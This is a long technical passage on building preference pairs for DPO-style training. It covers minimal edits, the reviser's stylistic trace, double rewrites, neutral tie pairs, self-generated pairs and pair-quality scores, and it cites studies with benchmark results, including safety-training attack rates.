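APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. DPO controls only the gap between them. The next table gives the change in score, in percentage points, on two versions of the question set. The first number is for the best of 18 checkpoints, and the number in brackets is the average of all 18.

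| Pairs | Objective | June 2024 questions | August 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | APO-zero | +7.65 (+2.93) | +5.95 (+4.39) |
| Revisions | DPO | +0.55 (−1.68) | +5.05 (+2.77) |
| Self-generated | APO-zero | +4.65 (+0.02) | +5.35 (+2.19) |
| Self-generated | DPO | +4.00 (+0.56) | +5.20 (+2.71) |
| Other models | APO-zero | +0.80 (−1.99) | +4.65 (+1.26) |
| Other models | DPO | +1.10 (−0.74) | +4.30 (+2.85) |
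| Unrevised stronger | APO-zero | −1.70 (−2.72) | −4.85 (−12.02) |
| Unrevised stronger | DPO | −5.00 (−6.94) | −3.10 (−4.40) |

### What the gains depend on

The 7.65-point gain usually quoted for this method closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo, but it depends heavily on the objective. On the June questions, revisions beat self-generated pairs by 3 points with APO-zero but trailed them by almost 3.5 with DPO.

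D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain this by how good the chosen responses are compared with the model's own. A revision by GPT-4 Turbo is usually better than anything Llama would write, so raising its likelihood helps, and APO-zero is designed to raise it. DPO behaved like APO-zero in the first steps and then like APO-down, which made the model worse when they trained it on revisions.

No single objective suits all edited pairs, though. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) built pairs by revising only the first passage that a reader disliked. APO-down worked better than DPO on these pairs, while DPO worked better on ordinary ranked pairs. The single-passage edits improved the model more than the ranked pairs did, but pairing the original with the result of many successive revisions improved it much more, so the smallest edit is not the best one if the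 goal is general quality.

The advantage of revisions also shrinks on the August questions, to 0.6 points with APO-zero, and with DPO the two kinds of pair are nearly equal. The June set has 988 questions, so chance can move a score by a point or two. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by their scores on the test questions also favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. The averages are more reliable, and revisions with APO-zero still lead on both sets by that measure. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers and the score is adjusted for length, self-generated pairs did better than revisions under both objectives.

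The unrevised stronger answers give the best evidence that the model learns from the difference between paired responses. When Llama imitated these answers, without any rejected responses, its best June score rose by 2.45 points, compared with 0.95 for imitating the revisions. When DPO trained Llama to prefer the same answers to its own, the score fell by 5 points. Since imitating the answers had improved the score, the contrast probably caused the drop. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that contrastive objectives will use any difference between the responses to reduce the loss, and that many differences in these pairs were unrelated to quality.

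However, all these scores measure general ability, not which feature the model learned. More than half of the 7.65 points came from one set of trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The experiment did not target a particular bad habit, so it cannot show that small edits are better at removing one.

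It did measure one surface feature, the length of the trained models' answers. DPO on revisions lengthened answers by an average of 966 characters, compared with 341 for DPO on self-generated pairs. Nobody had asked the reviser for longer answers, and the researchers had filtered out the largest changes in length.

### Narrow edits teach narrow lessons

Researchers in text classification tried the same idea five years earlier and called it counterfactually augmented data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to revise documents so that the correct label changed, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For example, a positive film review might become a negative one. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the revisions, and those trained on the revisions failed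 on the originals. Classifiers trained on both handled both and relied less on irrelevant cues, such as a film's genre.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) automated the edits by replacing important words with their antonyms. This improved accuracy on human-written counterfactuals by 12% to 25%.

Later results were mixed, and Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found two reasons. The first is that a classifier can fail to learn useful features that the editors leave unchanged. Joshi and He tested this on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They sorted the edits by type, such as inserting a phrase, changing a number or adding a negation,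 and trained classifiers on one type at a time. A classifier trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on negations. One trained on the same amount of unedited data scored 74.9% on insertions and 69.3% on negations.

A simple linear model explains the loss. If editors change only some of the properties that determine the label, the rest look as irrelevant as surface features. Joshi and He prove that when the edited properties carry less than about 77% of the signal, the trained model can be worse than one trained without edited data. With the amount of data held constant, adding more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset. Adding more edited examples soon stopped helping, because people kept making the same kinds of change.

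DPO is less affected by this problem, because a feature that never differs between the two responses in a pair mostly keeps the weight it had in the reference model. But the edits still need to vary. If every edit turns "Yes, that's right" into "No, that's not right", the pairs cover only the bluntest form of false agreement and include no reply that avoids the word "yes" but still builds on the user's mistake.

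Edits can also strengthen the correlation between a surface feature and the label. People who had to turn a true inference into a contradiction often just added "not", which made negation an even better clue to contradiction. On two sets of examples where that clue misleads, training on edited data lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% and from 63.3% to 55.7%. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that editors who are forbidden to use negation might find another shortcut.

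Having fewer differences therefore doesn't help much if one of those that remain recurs in every pair.

### The editor's trace

The weakest of the three premises is that an edit changes only what it is meant to change. When the same model revises every rejected response, it introduces its own writing patterns into all the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones. These patterns, called the editor's trace, may consist of a few extra words, a recurring phrase or a slightly more confident tone, each too small to notice in a single pair.

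Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) measured such habits in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They had three language models revise 86 student essays from 2021, each with expert feedback. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own essays, their use of each part of speech typically changed by no more than 5%. As measured by text embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays' meaning in many directions, while the models' all moved it in a similar direction.

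An edit can change both the confidence and the content of a claim. In one example, a student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

These numbers may overstate the trace in preference pairs, because a language model's answer probably resembles a reviser's prose more than a student essay does. But because the models' revisions shift text in a common direction, using several revisers would remove from the trace only the habits that the models do not share.

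The weight a model gives the trace depends on how reliably the edits remove the false agreement. In the best case for small edits, every edit removes it. If each edit also leaves a trace one tenth as large, both differences are constant across pairs, so the data cannot separate them, and gradient descent gives the trace a tenth of the weight it gives correction. The trace then contributes only about 1% of the margin. If some edits fail to remove the agreement, the trace becomes the more consistent difference and can get much more of the weight, as the constant trace did in the earlier example.

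The comparison of sizes also has to use the model's internal representation, where a change that looks tiny to a reader may be prominent and false agreement may be faint. If the trace were three times as prominent as the agreement, the same arithmetic would give the trace 90% of the margin.

Checking the edits with another model may miss such changes. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) planted one change of certainty, frequency or precision in each of 80 passages, such as "often" becoming "always", and tested whether four judge models could tell if the meaning had stayed the same. When the rest of the passage had also been reworded, they wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often. In one case, a judge labeled the shift from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the text. A short checklist of things to compare, including qualifications and causal claims,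 reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. The rewording often introduced other changes, so not all of the effect comes from the planted one.

### Rewriting both sides

If the trace is on only one side of the pair, one remedy is to put it on both. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed this idea to measure reward models. They wanted to know how much an attribute, such as positive sentiment, changes the score a reward model gives. Comparing a response with a rewritten version gives a biased answer, because the rewriter changes other things too. So they rewrite the response to remove the attribute, rewrite the result to restore it, and compare the two rewrites. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

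$$\delta=R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\text{Re}(y,w)$ rewrites $y$ so that the attribute is present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$). The original response drops out.

Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. GPT-4o, told to change only the opening, also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when the first rewrite removed the initial vowel, and stayed at −5.6 when a second rewrite restored it. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have wrongly attributed the typos' effect on the score to the vowel. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect grew more biased as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite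 estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on whether the rewriter adds or removes the attribute, and they must affect the score independently of the attribute. They stress that these conditions are sufficient and that the theorem shows only that the method can work.

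The same procedure can produce preference pairs. A trainer would start with a response that agrees with a false claim, then use the first rewrite, which corrects the user, as the chosen response and the second, which agrees again, as the rejected one. A habit that appears equally in both rewrites then gets no weight in the log-linear model, because it does not differ within the pair. A habit that varies at random also gets no weight, because its average difference is zero and it does not correlate with the correction.

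This method has two drawbacks. The rejected response is no longer the model's own text, so training discourages words that the model might never have produced. The rejected response has also been through the editor twice and the chosen response only once, so any editing artifact that builds up with each pass would be stronger in the rejected response. Starting half of the pairs from responses that already correct the user would balance the number of passes.

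A method that takes less work is to edit each pair only once, but vary the direction. In half of the pairs, the editor improves a bad response, and the edited text becomes the chosen response. In the other half, the editor spoils a good response, and the edited text becomes the rejected one. If the trace has size 0.1, the difference in trace between the chosen and rejected responses is +0.1 in the first half and −0.1 in the second, so both its mean and its cross term with the correction are zero. CLAIR only improves responses, so its trace is always in the chosen response.

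### Adding pairs that teach indifference

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines editing in both directions with tie pairs. Its method, Crome, first prompts a language model to identify which attributes make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. These causal pairs are meant to teach a reward model which attributes matter.

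Crome uses neutral pairs to teach the model which features don't matter. It takes two answers to one question, places both under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. An accurate answer about exercise and an inaccurate one are equally useless to someone who asked about tax law, so any remaining preference between them must come from surface features. The loss on a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible labels, the same as the expected loss with a label chosen by coin flip. The method doesn't require a list of surface features in advance, and it also covers features that change along with the edited attribute, such as length when a clearer answer is also longer.

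A Crome reward model built on Gemma-2-9B picked the better response in 87.8% of the comparisons in RewardBench, a standard test. Ordinary training reached 81.2%, and an earlier data augmentation method reached 82.5%. The gains were largest on safety and reasoning. Crome also did better on a second benchmark, which rewords or clutters the responses without changing their meaning.

In Crome's ablation, reward models trained with only the causal pairs did worse on both benchmarks than every version that also had neutral pairs. The targeted edits alone left the models partly reliant on surface features, even though Crome edits in both directions.

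Crome trains reward models, which score finished text, so its results don't settle the question for DPO. In DPO, the model being trained also has to write the text, and it would almost never answer a tax question with advice about exercise. It is unclear whether indifference learned on such odd combinations carries over to ordinary answers.

### Making the edit itself smaller

Other work tries to reduce the trace by training models to make smaller edits. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) addresses models that rewrite far more of a program than a bug requires. It trains them with a reward that depends on whether the repaired program works and how few changes the repair makes. A trainer could use a model trained this way as the reviser.

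In mathematics, the content limits the edit. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) builds DPO pairs from a wrong solution and a corrected version, which may share their first steps and diverge only at the error. In *Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026), a teacher model receives a student's wrong solution, a correct reference solution and an instruction to fix the errors with the smallest possible edits. The teacher then scores each token the student wrote instead of writing the correction. Tokens that fit a minimal correction should keep a high probability, and tokens that conflict with it should get a lower one. The data contains no text written by the teacher, though the teacher's preferences may still affect the scores.

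DPO limits how small the edits can usefully be, because it can lower the likelihood of the chosen response too when the two responses are nearly identical. Removing one known trace by hand also has risks. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty when training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, neither changed. The experiment used a penalty rather than edited pairs, but equalising length in a dataset could cause a similar shift if the revised responses also sound more confident.

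### When the agreement is also the politeness

These remedies work best when the unwanted difference is an accident of editing, but some differences follow from the edit itself. Suppose the model answers the Great Wall question with "You're absolutely right, and what a great thing to know! The wall is so long that you can see it from the Moon." The first words agree with the claim and are also the warmest part of the reply. An editor who removes only the agreement might leave "That's not right. The wall is long, but it is too narrow to see from the Moon."

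If every edit that removes agreement also removes warmth, the model learns to avoid both, and equally so if they are equally prominent. If the editor keeps the warmth in a fifth of the pairs, those pairs separate the two features, but the first step of training still reduces warmth 80% as much as agreement.

Rewriting twice does not separate agreement from warmth. The first rewrite removes both and the second restores both, because the rewriter expresses agreement with the warm phrase "you're right". The unintended change in warmth depends on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the first assumption behind RATE. Editing in both directions fails for the same reason.

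Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a related problem with reward models. They took existing pairs, rewrote the rejected response to exaggerate a bias such as vagueness, jargon or sycophancy, and trained on the result. Disagreement with human judges fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. They attribute the rise to overcorrection, since their reward models already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did. Their example of a sycophantic rewrite calls the user's question insightful and says "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", although the user had made no claim to agree with. Such pairs penalise praise at least as much as agreement, and people do not always mind praise.

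The trainer can separate the two features by varying them independently. For each false claim, she could write a warm correction, a curt correction, a warm agreement and a curt agreement, and pair each correction with each agreement. The chosen response is then warmer in one pair, less warm in another and equally warm in the other two. The mean difference in warmth is zero, and so is warmth's cross term with correction, so the log-linear model gives warmth no weight. The warm correction, which might begin "I can see why you'd think so, and it's a lovely image," is longer than the curt one, so she should make the warm agreement longer than the curt agreement too.

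This preserves the friendly tone but not everything the user may have liked about the original reply. Part of that reply's warmth came from telling the user "you're absolutely right", which a correction of a false claim cannot do.

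## Self-generated pairs

An editor's trace appears because someone other than the model writes one side of the pair. If the model being trained writes both sides, its habits of wording and layout appear in chosen and rejected responses alike, so no habit predicts the label unless the judge, usually a reward model, favours it.

### The judge's preferences

In the log-linear model, let $d=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$ be the feature difference between two independent samples. Both samples come from the same distribution, so $d$ is as likely as $-d$, and every feature has a mean difference of zero until the judge labels the pair. Any nonzero entry in $\mu$ must therefore come from the judge's choices. The second moments in $\Sigma$ don't depend on the judge, because swapping the two labels changes the sign of both factors in $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$.

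Suppose the judge prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(w^\top d)$, where $w$ lists the weight that the judge gives each feature. When these differences are small, $\mu\approx\tfrac12\Sigma w$, and the earlier formula gives

$$\tilde\theta^\star=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu\approx\frac{w}{\beta}.$$

The model learns weights proportional to the judge's. A judge with a weight of 0.8 on correcting the user and 0.4 on length would produce the "favoured length" pairs from the earlier table, and with $\beta=2$ the model learned weights of 0.4 and 0.2. So a trainer who switches to self-generated pairs no longer has to worry about authorship, but needs a judge whose preferences depend on false agreement and not much else. Many trainers also sample several responses and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest. This widens the gap in quality and in anything the reward model overrates.

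The same calculation works for pairs written by two different authors, as long as a judge labels each pair and the model can represent everything the judge looks at. When the model can't represent all of it, it helps if both answers come from the same author. If one of two authors is usually right, a model that has trouble telling true answers from false ones but can easily tell the authors' prose apart can use authorship as a substitute for truth. It can't do this with self-generated pairs, because both answers have the same author.

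### When authorship predicts the label

In mixed-source pairs with a fixed label, the mean difference in any habit is the difference between how often the two authors show it. Curci and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no feature then predicts the label with accuracy $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|p_c-p_r|$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates at which the chosen and rejected authors show the feature. When one author writes both responses, the rates are equal and the accuracy is one half.

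A feature can predict the chosen response within each subject even if it doesn't predict it across the whole dataset. Suppose the preferred author uses headings 40 percentage points more often than the other author in mathematics, and 40 points less often in programming. If the two subjects are equally common, headings predict nothing overall, but within each subject they identify the chosen response 70% of the time. A model can tell mathematics from programming, so it can learn to favor headings in one and avoid them in the other.

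Curci and colleagues tested how training changes when the same two models write every preference pair. They used the prompts from a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. In the original data, a judge had ranked answers from many models. The researchers replaced these with answers from one larger and one smaller model of the same family, and always preferred the larger model's answer. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while the replacements lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across several such pairings. Across all the models they trained, the share of training pairs ranked correctly was about 27% higher when the same two models wrote every pair, so the trained models were getting better at telling the responses apart without getting better at the tasks.

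Length does not seem to explain all of the poor results. The chosen answer was longer 82% of the time when Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the answers, but only 48% of the time when OLMo 2 7B and 1B wrote them, and the OLMo pairs also gave poor results. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on eleven formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, leaving out length. On mathematics questions, it ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

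Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average score of three of the four retrained models. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2 points instead of 0.8. The judged data still did better.

### Seven datasets for safety training

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared sources of pairs on a task where the trainer does have a particular behaviour in mind, helping with harmful requests. They first fine-tuned six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on general and safety examples. They then built seven preference datasets from the same 10,000 prompts, taken from a public safety dataset, and trained each model on each dataset with DPO.

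Three of the datasets always prefer an outside answer to the model's own. The outside answer is either the one human annotators chose in the original dataset, one by GPT-4o, or one by a larger open model. Two datasets pool answers from several models and use a reward model to pick the best and the worst. Another is the original human-labelled data. In the last, the reward model picks the best and worst of the model's own answers.

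Wang and colleagues tested each trained model on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, so lower is better.

| Training pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 0.1 | Mistral 0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
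| Human-chosen over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger model over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Best over worst, six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| Best over worst, eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Best over worst, own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

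The self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models. Some gaps are too small to mean much on 100 prompts, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen2, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompts from a second safety dataset. When they built the datasets from general prompts instead, scores on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense hardly depended on the source of the pairs, so a trainer who checked only general ability would have missed the difference.

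The largest improvement in the table comes from moving from datasets with a fixed outside author to pools from which a reward model chooses. Restricting the pairs to the model's own answers gives a further, smaller improvement. Wang and colleagues attribute the ranking to the data's similarity to the model's own output, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the pool of eleven models did better on average than the pool of six, which contained less text from other sources.

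They also report a second measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. By this measure, pairs from the pool of eleven models did as well as self-generated pairs for one model and better for the other five. Attacks on Mistral 0.3 succeeded 12% of the time after training on the pool and 68% after training on self-generated pairs. The two measures probably disagree because training on the pool taught the models standard refusal wording. In one example, the answer from a model trained on the pool begins with "Sorry, but I can't", while the answer from the model trained on its own answers calls the request inappropriate for the platform. GPT-4o gave both answers low scores for harm.

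The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps when GPT-4o was the fixed author, but it stayed fairly high and came down slowly with self-generated pairs. Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Its scores on the GPT-4o pairs clustered near 1 for chosen responses and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more on the self-generated pairs.

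They conclude that the models had learned superficial differences between the responses' authors. Across all the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier's loss was moderate. They call this a "sweet spot" between pairs that are too easy to separate and pairs whose labels carry too little information about safety.

### Separability as a warning sign

A loss that falls this quickly is worrying because the feature that lowers it first leaves little gradient for features that take longer to learn. At a loss of 0.01, the margin is about 4.6 and a pair's weight in the update is about fifty times smaller than at the start of training. If the model can recognise GPT-4o's prose at once but needs many examples to learn which requests are harmful, most of the gradient will be gone before it has learned the second.

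The intended feature can also make pairs easy to separate. In a perfect set of minimal edits, every chosen response corrects the user and every rejected one agrees, so a good classifier should be able to tell them apart every time. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the number of bold section headings was the intended feature and also separated the pairs perfectly. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. The model's answers averaged 5.9 headings before training and 81.1 afterwards, with nearly every word made into a heading. Reversing the labels brought the average down to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in each response left it at 6.1.

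A classifier that sees the whole response can show that some feature predicts the label, but not which one. Curci and colleagues' formatting classifier is more informative because it had no access to content. Low separability isn't reassuring by itself, since labels assigned by coin flip would also be hard to predict.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cue in three separate tests on the pairs that prefer human-chosen answers. They matched the average lengths of the two sides, removed stray formatting marks, and kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. The attack success rate was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them, respectively. With 100 prompts, none of these differences is clearly larger than chance could produce. The model may have relied on some other habit of the outside authors, but the experiments don't identify one.

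Another possible cause is the fixed label. If the model already refuses a harmful request and GPT-4o refuses it too, the pair marks the model's own refusal as rejected. Enough of these pairs could weaken the model's refusals even if the model learned nothing about GPT-4o's style. A reward model choosing among the model's own answers would usually mark the refusal as chosen.

Taking all the chosen answers from one model and all the rejected answers from another isn't always harmful. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers by Qwen 2.5 3B to answers by Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On 11 benchmarks, it matched Tülu 3, an open model trained from the same starting point on pairs that much stronger models wrote and GPT-4o judged. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took rejected solutions to mathematics problems from the same weak model throughout and chosen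 ones from steadily stronger models. As the gap widened, scores on science and programming rose, but scores on mathematics changed little.

These results conflict with those of Curci and colleagues, who also preferred responses from larger models to those from smaller models in the same family. The reason is unclear because the studies used different prompts, response-writing models and trained models. A stronger model's responses differ from a weaker one's in both quality and style, and a model trained on such pairs can learn some of each. Ability benchmarks would mostly measure what it learned about quality.

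Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. Authorship predicts the label here as well, but learning to write more like itself is unlikely to harm a model much.

### How much of the difference is worth learning

Huang and Goyal propose a score for the quality of a pair that takes both the wanted and the unwanted differences into account. They call it the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

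$$\text{DCRM}(y_c,y_r)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The term $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores high if the reward model rates the chosen response much higher than the rejected one, but the two are otherwise similar. The pair's score inherits the reward model's biases, so if the reward model favors emojis, adding one counts as an improvement.

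The experiment compared three types of dataset built on 60,000 general prompts. In the first, both responses come from the same model and a reward model ranks them. In the second, the responses come from two different models and a reward model ranks them. The third uses the same responses as the second but always marks the stronger model's response as preferred. The next table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

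| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 12.57 | 14.15 | 16.07 |
| Self-generated, ranked | 22.36 | 22.80 | 27.03 |
| Two other models, ranked | 14.13 | 20.01 | 22.36 |
| Two other models, fixed label | 13.26 | 10.31 or 17.79 | 16.81 |

The uncertain entry reflects a disagreement between the paper's main results and its appendix. The main results give a win rate of 10.31 for pairs that always prefer Gemma-2-9B to Mistral-7B, but the appendix gives 17.79 for those pairs and 10.31 for pairs that prefer Gemma-2-9B to Llama-3-8B. Either way, training on one dataset that always preferred the same stronger model's answers lowered this model's win rate from 14.15 to 10.31. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw a similar drop with unrevised answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

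The last two rows use the same responses, so comparing them shows the effect of the label. For Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the reward model had scored Gemma's answer higher in about 70% of pairs, so always labeling Gemma's answer as preferred reversed the other 30% or so. This makes authorship a perfect predictor of the label, like the constant trace in the earlier example, but it also adds labels that contradict the reward model's scores. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes did more damage.

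Huang and Goyal also checked what the models had learned. They asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in 200 training pairs, and counted a difference as desirable if it was relevant to quality and favoured the chosen response. They did the same for answers written by a model before and after training. For Llama-3.2-1B, fixing the label lowered the share of desirable differences only from 40% to 36% in the training data, but from 34% to 23% in the model's own answers.

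After Llama-2-7B learned to prefer Gemma's answers to Mistral's, it used more emojis, bold text and bullet points, as Gemma does. Huang and Goyal count five emoji tokens among the ten tokens whose frequency rose most. At least one token they class as an emoji is the code for a line break, so some of that change is in layout. The model's answers also became about a fifth shorter, and its win rate without the length adjustment fell from 10.43 to 8.99.

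In a second case, the same model learned to prefer human-written solutions to grade-school math problems over its own. The human solutions contain more digits, and the trained model produced repetitive, meaningless calculations. Its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

Across the datasets tested, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The reward margin alone had a correlation of 0.43, and the two distances had correlations of −0.51 and −0.55. On two other benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, the correlations for DCRM were 0.49 and 0.20. Self-generated pairs had the highest DCRM, from about two to more than thirty times that of the fixed-author pairs, so part of the correlation only reflects the difference between types of dataset.

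DCRM can also be used to select pairs from an existing pool. For Llama-3.2-1B, choosing the pair of its own answers with the highest DCRM score, instead of the pair with the largest reward margin, raised the win rate from 22.80 to 24.77. The gain for Llama-2-7B was negligible, perhaps because its answers were already similar. When Huang and Goyal chose the most similar pairs without considering the reward margin, Llama-2-7B reached only 14.81 instead of 22.41, which suggests that similar responses are useful only if they still differ in quality.

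### Does the shared author have to be the model itself?

Giving both answers in a pair the same author removes the authorship cue, even if that author isn't the model being trained. Huang and Goyal got the best results for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B from the model's own answers, but Llama-3.2-1B did better on ranked pairs written entirely by Llama-3-8B, with a win rate of 27.81. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found a bigger advantage for a model's own text. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers, but pairs written by a smaller model improved it by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the text's origin rather than its quality, though changing the author probably changed both.

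Using one model to write both responses also doesn't guarantee that the trained model learns the distinction the labels mark. Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, all written by a related 4-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from about 71.1% to as much as 73.0% when correct solutions were preferred to incorrect ones, and rose slightly less when the labels were reversed. If the model had mainly learned correctness, reversing the labels should have lowered its score. Lee and colleagues suggest that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning steps, which can be good even when the final answer is wrong.

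### Refusals in the model's own words

When the wanted response is rare, a trainer can prompt the model to produce it. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method to teach Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model from the video company Bilibili, to refuse unsafe requests. The report compares two kinds of chosen response, human-written refusals from a curated collection and refusals the model wrote when the system prompt told it to refuse. In both cases, the rejected response was the model's ordinary answer.

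The human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities. The model's own refusals had neither effect, and the developers adopted them. They attribute the difference to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. The human refusals had high perplexity, so training had to change the model a lot to make them likely. The report gives no figures for the comparison, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

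Their example suggests another cause. In response to a question about how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal apologises, says it can't answer for now and invites another question. The model's refusal explains that viruses damage systems and that spreading them is illegal, then suggests ways to protect a computer. The human-written text would fit any question, so a model could learn to produce it whatever the user asked, which would increase refusals of harmless requests. A human-written refusal that discussed viruses might have avoided the problem.

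These pairs are self-generated, but the trainer fixes the label in advance, so the earlier symmetry argument doesn't apply. Anything the system prompt changes besides refusal, such as a more formal tone, will differ consistently between the chosen and rejected responses.

### When the model rarely does what the trainer wants

Without a special prompt, self-generated pairs can only contain differences that already occur in the model's answers. If a model agrees with a false claim 90% of the time, two independent samples will differ on agreement in 18% of pairs. With five samples per prompt, about 41% of prompts will have at least one answer of each kind, but this five-sample figure drops to about 5% if the model agrees 99% of the time. When both answers in a pair agree with the claim, or both disagree, the judge has to choose on some other basis, and the model learns that. The trainer can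 discard those pairs, but may not have many left.

This may be why self-generated pairs don't suit every model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared them with pairs from an existing dataset of other models' answers, using the same reward model to label both. Llama-3-8B gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from its own answers and 3.1 from the existing ones. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the existing ones. Phi-2, which is weaker still, lost 1.6 points from its own. But after a first round on the existing pairs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3 from more of the existing data. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse responses and later benefits more from good responses of its own.

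Informal experiments from 2026, described in the comments on the forum post *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities*, show how hard it can be to train a rare behaviour. The comments don't give full methods or results. One participant tried to teach Qwen3-30B to talk like a pirate. Llama 8B wrote both responses in each pair, so the pairs were single-source but not self-generated. The chosen response was in pirate speech and the rejected one in ordinary English. Despite this clear difference, the model didn't learn to talk like a pirate. Longer training and a higher learning rate didn't solve the problem. Lowering $\beta$ helped most, but the pirate speech was still inconsistent, and the model sometimes produced only long strings of brackets and asterisks.

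A second participant generated the pirate responses with a system prompt and had the same failure with Qwen3-30B. The participant then added "Play the role of a fictional character in your response" to every user prompt in training and testing, and switched to the much larger Qwen3-235B. That model answered about 60% of new prompts like a pirate. Because the participant changed the model and the prompt together, the result doesn't show which change mattered. Another participant doubted that model size made much difference.

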